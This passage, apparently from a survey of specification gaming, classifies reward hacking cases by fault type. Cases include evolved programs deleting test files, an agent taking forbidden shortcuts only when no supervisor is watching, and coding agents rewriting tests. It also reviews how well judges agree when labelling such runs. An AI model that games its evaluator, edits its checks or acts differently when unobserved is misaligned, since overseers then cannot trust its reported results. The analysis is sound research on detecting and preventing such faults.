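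This case differs from the robot hand because the labelling model had access to the code, so a better model might have ignored the comments.

### Evaluators that the learner changes

GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by artificial evolution, produced two exploits that look alike but have different causes. It makes random changes to the software and favours versions that pass more of the user-written tests.

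Lehman and colleagues describe a sorting program that passed its tests by returning an empty list. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and an empty list contains nothing out of order. The tests ran as written, but they should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input. The case is therefore a scoring error, not an altered evaluator.

In the other case, a program deleted the files of correct answers. Programs were scored on how closely their output matched those files, so the test code then had nothing to compare the output with. Many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were clearly broken.

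Researchers can look for an altered evaluator by regularly running a program they know is broken and checking that it still fails. This separates the two cases because the sorting test would still fail a program that outputs 3, 1, 2, however many empty lists it had passed, whereas the comparison would pass any program once the answer files were gone.

A random change to the code was enough to cause the deletion, without any understanding of the test, because the program had permission to delete the files. The program's rivals then received perfect scores too, so the deletion gave it no advantage, and from then on selection could no longer favor good programs over bad ones.

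GenProg also produced programs that slept forever. The researchers had limited each program's processor time to stop runaway computations, but a sleeping program uses none. This is a reward fault because the researchers measured processor time correctly but needed to limit total running time instead.

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a case from the early 1980s in which a program altered its evaluator. Eurisko, which earned points for creating valuable items, inserted its own name as the creator of items that were already worth a lot. Language-model agents that edit their own tests are a recent example of the same mechanism.

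### Closing the gap

The right repair depends partly on whether the evaluator's input contains enough information to tell success from failure. In the robot hand case the input lacked that information, so the researchers added the depth cues and reported that this solved the problem. The ACES researchers also changed the input, removing the descriptions so that the labelling model received only the code.

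Some outcomes are too complex for a person to judge even with better cues. Leike and colleagues suggest training other AI systems to help. For example, a person judging a novel written by an AI could use assistants to summarise the plot and check the grammar. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate as people used each generation of assistants to train the next.

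#### Retraining the reward model

When an evaluator has the information it needs but scores it wrongly, the designer can correct it with more examples. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. In ordinary training, once the agent used an exploit often, it appeared in the clips, the annotator marked it down, and the reward model changed. Performance still dropped temporarily in some runs while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

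This is good evidence, but it comes from favourable conditions, because the simulated annotator followed the real score and could not mistake a near miss for a hit. Human annotators did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because they tried to reward promising moves. This sometimes created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated a useless behaviour.

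A more basic limit is that retraining corrects only the errors that annotators can recognise. People judged new clips of the robot hand's behaviour throughout training, and the behaviour still misled them.

Changing the type of judgement may also help. Rainbow Teaming replaced its classifier's scores with a judge that compared answers, and found the judge more resistant to the exploit.

#### Independent measurements

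A second measurement helps if it is unlikely to fail in the same situation as the first. In NetHack, the designers could have checked which level the agent was on, since the real Oracle never appears on the first level. In the corridor, they could put a scale under cell 5 and give the reward only when both the scale and the light detector register the parcel. Shading the detector would then no longer be rewarded, and walking to cell 5 would be the best option again.

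The second measurement doesn't have to happen every time. Suppose the designer inspects a random fraction p of reported deliveries and gives no reward if the parcel is missing. Shading the sensor is then worth 9(1 − p) on average, which is less than the 7.29 for walking if p is above 0.19. If the robot also receives a penalty of 10 when an inspection finds the parcel missing, the average falls to 9(1 − 2p), and inspecting about one delivery in ten is enough.

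Random checks work only if the learner cannot tell when they will happen. In another gridworld by Leike and colleagues, an agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden cell. It loses 30 points for crossing the cell when a supervisor is present, which is the case in half of the episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, so it scores highest by taking the shortcut whenever it is alone. If it could not see this, it would lose an average of 15 points per crossing. Since it also loses 1 point per step, the shortcut would be worthwhile only if it saved more than 15 steps. Digital organisms have similarly learned to recognise a test.

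In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so a sensor that breaks in that state can mislead it. Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent get independent information about a state while it is elsewhere. A household robot could learn the value of standing in the shower while it is in the kitchen, where water can't short-circuit its sensor. With several sources for each state, the agent can compare them and discard the false ones. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this can sometimes overcome systematic sensor errors completely, provided the number of wrong sources is limited. If at most q can be wrong, 2q + 1 sources always include a correct majority.

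#### Protecting the evaluator

The GenProg test should have run where the evolved program could not write to the test's files, because more accurate scoring would not have protected them. It should also have treated a missing file as an error instead of a perfect match. Either change would have stopped this exploit, but only the first would also have protected the test code. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually got working repairs from GenProg by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours.

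Protecting the files would not have stopped the empty list from passing, because the test it passed had not been modified. A designer also cannot put every evaluator out of the system's reach. A bumper sensor works only if the robot can bump into things with it, and a camera has to face the robot it is recording. For physical tasks, the designer can secure the software that processes the readings but still needs another way to check that the readings are true.

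## Faults in the rules for ending an episode

In a termination fault, the timing of an episode's end makes unintended behaviour rewarding. This can happen even when the environment, rewards and measurements are all as the designer intended, because the learner partly controls how long the episode lasts and its total reward depends on that length.

Suppose an agent can end the episode now for a final reward F, or wait one step, collect r and then end it. With a discount factor γ, waiting is worth r + γF, so the agent does better to wait if

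r > (1 − γ)F.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the right-hand side is zero, so only the sign of r matters. The agent does best to finish quickly if it loses a little at every step, and to carry on if it gains a little. If r is zero and F is a loss, discounting favours delay because a later loss counts for less. An agent that can delay for ever avoids the loss altogether, with or without discounting.

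A small penalty per step encourages an agent to finish quickly, and a small bonus for staying upright helps a robot learn to walk. Either can go wrong when the agent finds a way to end or prolong the episode that the designer didn't anticipate.

### A corridor with an exit

In the corridor task, the robot starts in cell 1 with a parcel for cell 5. Suppose the designer charges 1 point per step, pays 2 for delivery, and adds an exit at cell 0 that ends the episode. Without discounting, the totals are:

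| Behaviour | Steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving through the exit | 1 | −1 |
| Delivering the parcel | 4 | −4 + 2 = −2 |
| Pacing until time runs out | 40 | −40 |

The robot goes to cell 0 because ending the episode there scores −1, while delivering the parcel scores −2. The designer can fix this by raising the reward for delivery above 3, which brings the total for delivering above −1. Alternatively, the designer can keep the reward at 2 and let the episode continue after the robot reaches cell 0. A robot that visits cell 0 and then delivers the parcel now scores −6 + 2 = −4, and one that never delivers scores −40, so direct delivery is best at −2.

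The second repair is more robust. If the exit is m steps away, the goal is n steps away and each step costs c, the payment has to exceed c(n − m). From cell 2 it only has to exceed 1, so a designer who tested the faulty task with the robot starting there would see it deliver every parcel. If the corridor were four cells longer, a robot starting in cell 1 would need a payment above 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold in the original corridor rises from 3 to about 3.35. Potential-based shaping would not help, because it preserves the best behaviour, which here is leaving.

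If the reward per step is positive instead of negative, the robot delays delivery. With 1 point per step and 2 points for delivery, going directly takes four steps and earns 6 points, while pacing about and delivering on the fortieth step earns 42.

### Learners that hurried or delayed the end

In the Atari game Road Runner, an agent profited from a death that did not end the episode. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that dying at a precise moment makes the agent repeat part of level 1, where it earns more points than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. The entry for this case in *Specification Gaming Examples* cites that paper but says the agent deliberately dies as level 1 is ending so that it won't lose on level 2, which wrongly makes it appear to be leaving early to escape steady losses.

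Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck. Even so, *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) reports that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner with an exploit very unlike human play.

PlayFun, the program that made a hockey player disappear, also exploited the small penalty for dying in the game Bubble Bobble. It deliberately let its character die because the game then moved the character to the starting position, which was a quick way to travel. It played more carefully on its last life, when another death would have ended the game.

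The same program, PlayFun, uses a short recording of a person playing to find values in the game's memory that tend to rise, then searches for button presses that make them rise. It played Tetris badly, stacking the pieces without completing a single line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed. Pausing carried no penalty and losing scored badly, so this is the case where r is about zero and F is a loss. The designer could disable the pause button, or set a time limit and count an unfinished game as lost.

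*Specification Gaming Examples* describes a related case in which researchers evolved players for a strategy game. A player that lost was more likely to be eliminated, and several players evolved ways to crash the game, an ending that nobody had thought to score.

The case of the Go program is harder to interpret. *A Funny Thing Happened On The Way to Reimplementing AlphaGo in Go* (Chew, 2018) describes rebuilding AlphaGo in the programming language Go. According to the spreadsheet, the program learned to pass forever if passing was allowed. Under the normal rules, two passes in a row end the game. If those rules applied, the program was finishing its games almost at once, on a nearly empty board. If passes did not end the game, it may have been putting off a loss, as in the Tetris case. Banning passes would stop the behaviour either way, but the designer would then need another rule for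 when a game is over.

Steady rewards more directly encourage an agent to delay the end of an episode. In another entry, a simulated robot meant to make pancakes learned to maximise the pancake's time off the ground by throwing it as high as possible.

### What a height limit was doing

The simulated humanoid pushed itself along with its hips after researchers removed a height limit that had ended the episode whenever its torso dropped too low. Dharna and colleagues explain why such limits are common in walking tasks.

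The limit had saved computing time by stopping an episode once the robot was falling. It had also made learning easier, because the algorithm evaluates an action by the reward that follows it. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for 100 steps of good walking, then falls and loses half a point per step for the remaining 900 as it thrashes and wastes energy. Its total is 100 − 450 = −350, so the algorithm rates the good steps poorly. If the episode ends at the fall, the total is 100 and the algorithm reinforces the walking.

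The limit's third, less obvious effect was to rule out all gaits that keep the torso low, whether or not they work. The researchers removed it because they wanted to find as many different gaits as possible. Their method, presented in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), distinguishes gaits by the share of time each foot touches the ground. They had assumed that this share could not be near zero for both feet at once, but the humanoid achieved it by gliding on its hips with its torso and hands in the air.

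This was arguably a success for researchers looking for variety, but it would be a failure for someone who wanted a walking robot, and it would show that the ending rule had been enforcing part of the goal. The usual reward in this task is for forward progress, stability and low energy use, and includes nothing about feet.

### Time limits as interruptions

Many episodes end only because time runs out. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of time limit that programs often treat alike. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as in a football match. Other tasks have no natural end, and the designer restarts the agent periodically only to give it more varied experience.

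If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one example by Pardo and colleagues, the agent can stay where it is for 0 points or jump into a trap. It gets 1 point for jumping but loses 1 point for every later step in the trap. Jumping with k steps remaining afterwards therefore earns 1 − k points, so the best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent that can't observe the time left can't learn this plan, and does best to stay where it is.

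The researchers saw similar behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and for staying upright. When it had access to a clock in 300-step episodes, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end. This is a good strategy if the aim is to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, but it is a termination fault if the designer wants a robot that keeps hopping, because the lunge increases total reward only if the episode ends before the fall reduces later reward. In another setting, with no clock and no discounting, the robot stood still and collected the bonus for staying upright.

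For tasks with no natural end, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating the time limit as an interruption. Many algorithms keep an estimate v(s) of the future reward from each state s. After a step that earns r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate for the previous state towards a target:

- r, if the task itself ended the episode;
- r + γv(s′) otherwise, including when time ran out.

In the original corridor, the reward for delivery is 10, there is no penalty per step and the discount factor is 0.9. Cell 4 is worth 10 because the next step delivers the parcel, so the target for moving from cell 3 to cell 4 is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the robot makes that move on step 40 and the program treats the timeout as a real ending, the target is 0. The learner then receives both targets for the same move, and its estimate settles between them.

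With the correct target, Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time, after training on episodes of only 200 steps. The Gymnasium library distinguishes termination from truncation, which gives a program the information it needs to compute that target.

The method depends on a reasonable estimate of v(s′), which the agent can form only if it has explored enough. Pardo and colleagues suggest varying the starting states to help with exploration. The method also leaves the survival bonus in place, so standing still can still be rewarding. The designer also has to know which kind of time limit the task has. If a robot is meant to hop indefinitely, showing it the remaining time and treating the timeout as a real ending encourages the final lunge.

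### Final states in learned rewards

Some programs learn their reward from examples, but the formula for that reward can determine whether it is positive or negative before any learning starts. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this problem in adversarial imitation learning, where a network called the discriminator compares the learner's actions with recordings of an expert. The discriminator gives each action a score D between 0 and 1, with higher scores for actions more like the expert's, and a formula turns D into a reward.

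| Reward formula | Sign | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | Prolonging the episode |
| log D | Never positive | Ending the episode early |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either, but tends to be negative early in training | Ending early, at least at first |

After an episode ends, the learner usually receives zero reward. This is worse than continuing under the first formula and better than continuing under the second, whatever the expert did. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners using the third formula commonly end episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert. The Road Runner entry seemed to describe the same escape from steady losses, but did not.

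They show the opposite problem with a task that has a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes straight from start to middle to goal. A learner goes from start to middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. For that learner, an ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for moving from start to middle, D = 2/3 for the final move, and D = 0 for the backward move, which the expert never makes. With the first formula and natural logarithms, these moves earn about 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are

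- direct route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78;
- detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 ≈ 2.44.

The detour wins even though the discriminator has correctly identified the backward move as unlike the expert's.

The effect of a wrong sign in the reward can also be mistaken for successful learning. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every action in Hopper, so the robot received the same positive reward at each step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the robot earned more by staying up. On a simulated arm that had to reach or push blocks quickly, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

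Their repair assigns a reward to the time after the episode ends. The program adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and the discriminator learns whether the expert tends to get there. If that state earns rₐ per step, the final action is worth its own reward plus γrₐ/(1 − γ), instead of its own reward alone. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The drawbacks, according to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), are that a task of finite length becomes infinite and that the programmer has to modify the environment to add the extra states.

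### A separate category or a mixture?

Absorbing states provide a good argument against treating termination faults as a separate category. The transition into such a state belongs to the environment, and the zero the agent receives from then on belongs to the reward, so any termination fault can be described as a mistake in one or the other. The repair test doesn't decide between them, because the designer of the corridor can either increase the reward or change the environment by walling off the exit. The humanoid case is just as ambiguous. Dharna and colleagues classify it as an environment fault, but a reward that required the robot to use its feet would also have prevented the hip gait. Termination faults are also a small share of the record, so merging them into the other categories would move few cases.

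The lunging hopper is hard to reclassify in this way, because its physics was correct and distance was a sensible thing to reward. Pardo and colleagues argue that a time limit used only for training is not part of the environment, and their fix changes neither the physics nor the rewards.

A designer can also detect many of these faults by making every episode equally long and letting the reward or cost per step continue after the agent has finished or left. In the corridor, leaving then scores −40 and delivering scores −40 + 2 = −38, so the incentive to leave disappears. In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon would still beat racing, because the agent earns more points in the same time. The corridor's cost per step became a problem only when the robot could choose how many times to incur it, and a designer who examined only the size of each penalty could easily miss that.

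This is reason enough to keep the category, but some of the cases above fit it better than others. Road Runner probably belongs with the repeatable bonuses, since replaying level 1 would still earn points in an episode of fixed length. The Tetris pause would also still work, but because a fixed length does not determine how to score a game that is still paused when time runs out. That decision is part of the termination rule, so the pause remains a termination fault.

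## Cases that fit several categories, and whether judges agree

The repair test sometimes points to more than one part of a task, as it did for the corridor with an exit, and many documented cases have the same problem. Asking three more questions alongside the repair test can help:

- Repair: which single part of the task would have to change for the behaviour to stop earning reward?
- Design: did somebody choose the wrong design, or implement a sound design incorrectly?
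- Faultless environment: would the behaviour still score if the environment worked exactly as its designer meant it to?
- Independent measurement: would another way of measuring what the rule rewards confirm the score?

If the behaviour would not score in an environment without faults, the environment is at fault. If an independent measurement contradicts the score, the evaluator is at fault. If neither test finds a fault, the reward or the termination rule is probably at fault, and making all episodes equally long helps to tell which. The design test is coarser and follows Krakovna's distinction between a wrongly designed reward function and a wrongly implemented one.

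The tests give the same classification for the simpler corridor faults. Shuttling in and out of cell 3 for the repeatable bonus results from a design error and calls for a new rule. It would still score in a faultless corridor, and the robot actually enters the cell many times. Shading the light detector would also score in a faultless corridor, but a scale under cell 5 would show that no parcel had arrived. If the robot exploited the collision bug, the scale would show that the parcel had arrived, but the trick would fail in a corridor with sound physics.

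### Two exploits in one StarCraft benchmark

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, counting lost shield points as well as lost hit points. Units of one race, the Protoss, regain their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that agents passed up chances to eliminate Protoss units, let their shields recover, and then damaged them again.

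Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 100 shield points. Killing it at once earns 200. Stripping its shields ten times, letting them recharge in between, and then killing it earns 100 + 10 × 100 = 1,100. By all four tests, the fault is in the reward. The reward rule needs changing, the designers chose it deliberately, recharging shields are a normal part of StarCraft, and the agents actually inflicted the damage.

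Turning off shield regeneration, a change to the environment, would also end the farming, but it would remove a feature the designers presumably wanted to keep. Deducting points whenever a shield recovers would leave the game itself unchanged and bring the total back to 1,100 − 900 = 200.

The other StarCraft exploit is much harder to classify. Agents left the area they controlled so that the game's built-in AI fought for them. Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, recalls that in early experiments without shaping rewards, the agents' rewards were rising, and the team thought they were learning to fight until it watched the battles.

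At least four repairs would have worked, one for each kind of fault:

- The researchers could change what happens at the boundary, so that the built-in AI never takes over. They did this.
- They could add a penalty for leaving to the reward.
- They could end the battle and count it as a loss when a unit leaves.
- If the rule was meant to reward only the agents' own victories, they could make the evaluator check who was giving the orders.

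The design test doesn't help much, because Foerster doesn't say whether a programmer intended the built-in AI to take over stray units. The faultless-environment test suggests that the fault is in the environment, because the researchers had in mind battles in which only the learning agents gave orders. The result of the independent measurement depends on what the rule was. A count of destroyed enemy units would confirm a victory, but a log of commands would show that the built-in AI had won it.

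Dharna and colleagues broke this tie by following the researchers' choice of repair, which put the case under the environment.

### Cases in which the tests disagree

Researchers fixed another exploit by changing both the environment and the reward, so the fix doesn't settle which category the case belongs to. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, one team of agents earned reward for staying hidden and the other for finding them. The first version of the playground had no edge. The hiders, who had a head start, grabbed a movable wall and ran backwards forever, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the playground and also penalised agents according to how far they went outside it. Dharna and colleagues put the case under the environment but say it could easily have gone under the reward.

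The hiders really were hidden, so the evaluator was sound. The trick would fail in a bounded playground. The missing boundary was a design error, but it doesn't fit naturally into Krakovna's distinction, which covers only errors in the reward function.

Seekers among the same agents later learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because agents could apply a force to themselves even when off the ground. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the simulator. But if the programmers meant to let agents push themselves in mid-air, the fault was in the design rather than the code.

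#### One model with two jobs

Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The fitness function came from a physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, which is physically impossible.

Placing all the atoms at one point could give the lowest total energy if a model adds up an energy for every pair of atoms and wrongly gives its lowest value to pairs at zero distance. Sixty atoms at one point make 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 of these pairs, while a buckyball, a real hollow molecule of 60 carbon atoms, has only 90 bonds.

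The energy model has to change, but it was both the physics and the fitness function, so knowing what to repair doesn't determine the fault's category. The arrangement would not score in a correct model, which suggests an environment fault. But a correct calculation of its energy would also contradict the score, which suggests an evaluator fault. The evaluator seems slightly the better choice if the program only scored lists of positions and never simulated the atoms' movement, though choosing the environment would not be a mistake.

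#### A circuit that listened to the laboratory

Bird and Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal. They left out capacitors, which usually set the frequency in such a circuit. According to Dharna and colleagues, the fitness function rewarded circuits for producing any measurable signal, matching the target frequency and keeping it steady.

One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio receiver, using tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The amplified signal was steady enough to score well because the test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, which is 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

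Bird and Layzell could have changed the environment by shielding the circuit from radio waves, the evaluator by sampling the circuit's output for longer, or the reward by no longer rewarding signals that were only noise. The circuit would not have scored in a shielded laboratory, which suggests a problem with the environment, but the oscilloscope readings did not match the score, which suggests a problem with the evaluator.

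The tests give different answers because the circuit's signal was unsteady and also came from outside the circuit. A longer sample would have rejected this circuit but might have accepted one that picked up a steadier broadcast. Shielding would have blocked the signal in both cases. If the aim was a self-contained oscillator, the environment is the better label, and Dharna and colleagues classify the case that way. That label is a little odd, though, because it treats ordinary radio waves in a real room as a fault.

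#### New screens or new places

Peter Whidden wanted an agent to explore the world of the video game Pokémon Red. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the program stored shrunken images of the screen and gave a reward whenever the current screen had no close match among them. The agent soon left the starting room, but then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and people walking about kept producing new images. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

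The threshold could belong to the rule or to the evaluator, depending on how one states the rule. If the rule was "see new screens", the program measured it correctly, but the rule was a poor guide to exploration. If the rule was "visit new places", comparing images was a bad way to measure it, and the character's position on the map would have shown that the score was wrong. Whidden describes the reward as being for new screens, so this is probably a reward fault.

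#### A bug in the score and a bug in the game

By every test, the case of the text generator whose reward had the wrong sign is an evaluator fault. The repair is to the code that calculates the reward, the error was in the implementation, the environment is irrelevant, and anybody reading the obscene output would disagree with the score. But the case may not belong in the record at all, because the generator found no loophole. The program directly rewarded the opposite of what its designers had specified. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes the case, which is reasonable if the stated objective means the code that ran, but not if it means the rule the designers had in mind.

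The Q\*bert agent benefited when the game failed to start its next level. Lehman and colleagues treat this as unintended debugging, while Krakovna calls it reward tampering.

The labels are closer in meaning than they sound, because both place the error in the implementation and neither implies that the agent changed any code. But "unintended debugging" covers bugs anywhere in the software or hardware, while Krakovna's definition concerns the reward function. The repair test points to an environment fault because the next level should have started. If the game was also awarding points for hops that should have earned nothing, its scoring code was faulty too. A classifier cannot settle this without knowing why the level failed to start.

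| Case | Parts whose repair would work | Type of error | Would it score in a faultless environment? | Would an independent measurement confirm the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming shields | Reward | Design | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving the controlled area | Any of the four | Unclear | No | Only if it doesn't matter who won |
| Running off with a wall | Environment or reward | Design | No | Yes |
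| Superimposed carbon atoms | One model that is both environment and evaluator | Unclear | No | No |
| Evolved radio | Environment, evaluator or reward | Design | No | No |
| Watching flowers | Reward or evaluator | Design | Yes | For new screens, but not for new places |
| Reversed reward sign | Evaluator | Implementation | Yes | No |
| Q\*bert | Environment, possibly evaluator | Implementation | No | Unclear |

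### Does a category describe the case or its repair?

The StarCraft case suggests an argument against classifying by mechanism at all:

1. A case belongs to a category because changing that part of the task would stop the behaviour from earning reward.
2. In many cases, changing any one of several parts would do this.
3. Nothing about the behaviour, the task or the score makes one of those changes the right one.
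4. The category therefore depends on which change the researchers made, and that may reflect cost, habit or which code they were able to edit.
5. So the category describes the researchers' choice and not the case.

The second premise is true but too easy to satisfy, because a designer can stop almost any exploit by adding a penalty for it. A penalty for jumping around while the platforms blink would have stopped the Q\*bert agent, but nobody would say that the rules of Q\*bert had been missing such a penalty. If repairs like this count, almost every case is a reward fault.

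A stricter version of the repair test counts a change only if it corrects the mistaken assumption behind the exploit, so that it would also stop similar exploits. Under this version, the reversed-sign case has only one repair, and the argument doesn't affect it. The hide-and-seek case remains unsettled because an outer wall and a penalty for distance both correct the assumption that agents would stay nearby.

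The third premise leaves out the designer's intentions, which already rule out turning off the Protoss shields. They also bear on the question that helped with the 20-metre lens: whether the designer would ever accept the behaviour in exchange for a better result. Researchers who want to train their own agents to fight would not be satisfied by any number of victories won by the game's built-in AI. They meant to exclude such victories altogether, so by this standard the StarCraft case is an environment fault, and it would still be one if they had chosen a penalty. The same reasoning makes running off with a wall an environment fault.

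A defender of the argument could reply that nobody wrote these intentions down, and that researchers asked later may adjust their memories to fit the repair. This is a real problem for anyone sorting old cases, but some cases may still have a right category, even if it is hard to discover.

The step to the fourth premise is weaker, because the task already determined which changes would have worked before anyone chose one. Two teams could repair the StarCraft exploit differently and still agree on the list of possible repairs. The argument therefore succeeds against a rule that classifies borderline cases by the repair somebody made, but not against a classification that records every part whose repair would have worked. Under that classification, one case can appear in several categories, so the category totals may add up to more than the number of cases.

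### Measuring agreement

If the categories are clear enough to use, people who classify the same cases separately should mostly choose the same labels. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but this can be misleading. Two judges who nearly always answer "no gaming" will agree most of the time even if they are guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

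where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Several recent studies report kappa for judgements about recorded runs of AI systems. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three machine-learning tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test but fails on hidden data. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected a model's attempts at programming problems under instructions that permitted shortcuts such as rewriting the tests. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to repair broken software systems and had four language models rate each run as honest, suspicious or an exploit.

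The other two studies used human experts. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had reinforcement learning researchers label episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and other tasks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) had software engineers review generated records of coding agents at work.

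| Study | Judges | Runs | Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Two language models | 107,035 | Did a shortcut occur? | 95.9% | 0.90 |
| Jiang and colleagues | One person, compared with the final labels | 305 | Did a shortcut occur? | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| Jiang and colleagues | The same person | 305 | Which category? | 78.5% | – |
| Prasad and colleagues | Two language models | 1,258 | Did gaming occur? | 93.6% | 0.872 |
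| Fu and colleagues | Four language models, compared in pairs | 2,272 | How serious was it? | 44.4–89.3% | 0.121–0.670 |
| Shihab and colleagues | Three researchers | 2,156 | Gaming labels | – | 0.847 |
| *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* | Three engineers | 517 kept after review | Realism, presence, type and difficulty | – | 0.82 |

#### Whether gaming occurred

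Judges usually agree about whether gaming occurred, but the conditions in these studies made agreement easier. Prasad and colleagues told their judges which shortcut each task contained and showed them the scores on the hidden data. Someone reading an old anecdote about a simulated creature doesn't have this information.

Agreement fell on the one task that had no correct solution to find. Its labels were coin flips, so an honest agent could expect to be right only half the time. The two judges agreed on 86.4 percent of these runs, which is not much below their overall figure, but kappa dropped to 0.521. One judge found gaming in 11.7 percent of the runs and the other in 21.0 percent, so they would have agreed about 72 percent of the time by chance:

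0.117 × 0.210 + 0.883 × 0.790 ≈ 0.72.

Prasad and colleagues explain that the judges had different thresholds for noise. An agent that tries many models will eventually beat 50 percent by luck, and the judges had to decide when this became gaming.

Agreement between language models also doesn't guarantee that they are right. Prasad and colleagues compared two model judges with people on 25 runs, most of them deliberately chosen to be difficult. Each judge matched the human label in 19 cases. The judges agreed with each other in 23 cases, but in five of those their shared label differed from the human one. The sample is too small and too weighted toward difficult runs to give an overall error rate.

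The low agreement figures from Fu and colleagues also mostly reflect different thresholds. Claude Opus 5 rated 85.0 percent of runs as honest and GPT-6 Astra only 31.7 percent, so the two could have agreed on at most about 47 percent of runs, even if they had ranked every run in the same order. They agreed on 44.4 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had a kappa of only 0.204, but the correlation between their rankings was 0.854. These judges largely agreed about which runs looked worse but disagreed about how bad a run had to be before they called it suspicious.

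The comparison also leaves out 728 of the 3,000 runs, mainly because some judges refused to assess them. If the refused runs were unusual, agreement on the full set could be higher or lower.

Judges sometimes disagree over definitions even when the evidence is clear. In the human check by Jiang and colleagues, the annotator disagreed with the final labels on nine runs. In five, the agent had edited the tests, and the annotator did not count this as a shortcut. Two were borderline cases in which the program handled a visible test input as a special case. In the remaining two, the language model that supplied the labels was wrong to object to a program that always printed the same output, because that output was correct for every input.

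#### What kind of gaming it was

Agreement about categories is lower, and far fewer studies have measured it. In the same check of 305 runs, agreement was 97.0 percent on whether there was a shortcut and 78.5 percent on its exact category. At least 90 of the runs were labeled as having no shortcut. If the 78.5 percent includes those runs, agreement on the type of shortcut was probably even lower.

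Jiang and colleagues give no kappa for the categories. If chance agreement were 20 percent, the observed agreement of 78.5 percent would give a kappa of about 0.73. That is respectable but well below the kappa of 0.94 for whether a shortcut occurred.

Even so, this result doesn't show that judges would struggle with the four faults. Most of the disagreements were over two narrow distinctions: writing in the expected outputs versus adding special treatment for particular inputs, and tampering with the tests versus bypassing the evaluation in some other way. All of these usually make a test suite report a success that did not happen, so a classifier using the four faults would call nearly all of them evaluator faults, which would remove much of the disagreement. But the study offers little evidence about harder boundaries, such as the one between the reward and the environment, because its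 tasks contained few cases near them.

Asking judges for a single label may also be a mistake. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, about 39 percent of all instances involved more than one type of hack. The most common overlap was between modifying tests and writing code aimed at particular test cases. The final collection had 517 runs, of which 249 were harmless. If the 39 percent is a share of all 517, about three-quarters of the runs that contained a hack contained more than one type. Two judges who noticed the same hacks in a run could easily choose different labels if each had to pick only one.

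The kappa of 0.82 in that study appears alongside the share of runs that the engineers accepted. They judged whether each run was realistic and how hard the hack was to detect, as well as its type, so the kappa may not measure how well they agreed about types.

Prasad and colleagues asked their judges to sort gaming runs by mechanism, with categories such as leaking test data, selecting favourable runs and rewriting the scoring code. The judges could choose several categories for one run. However, the agreement figures cover only the earlier question of whether gaming had occurred. The ratings in *Incident-Arena* measure severity, not mechanism.

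Combining data from different studies does not fill this gap. *RH-Detect* (2026) brings together examples from eleven public sources and assigns them to one set of categories, using the information that came with each source. The resulting labels are uniform, but that is not evidence that independent judges would have chosen them. If two sources used the same word for different things, converting their labels could carry the confusion into the combined set.

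#### The older cases

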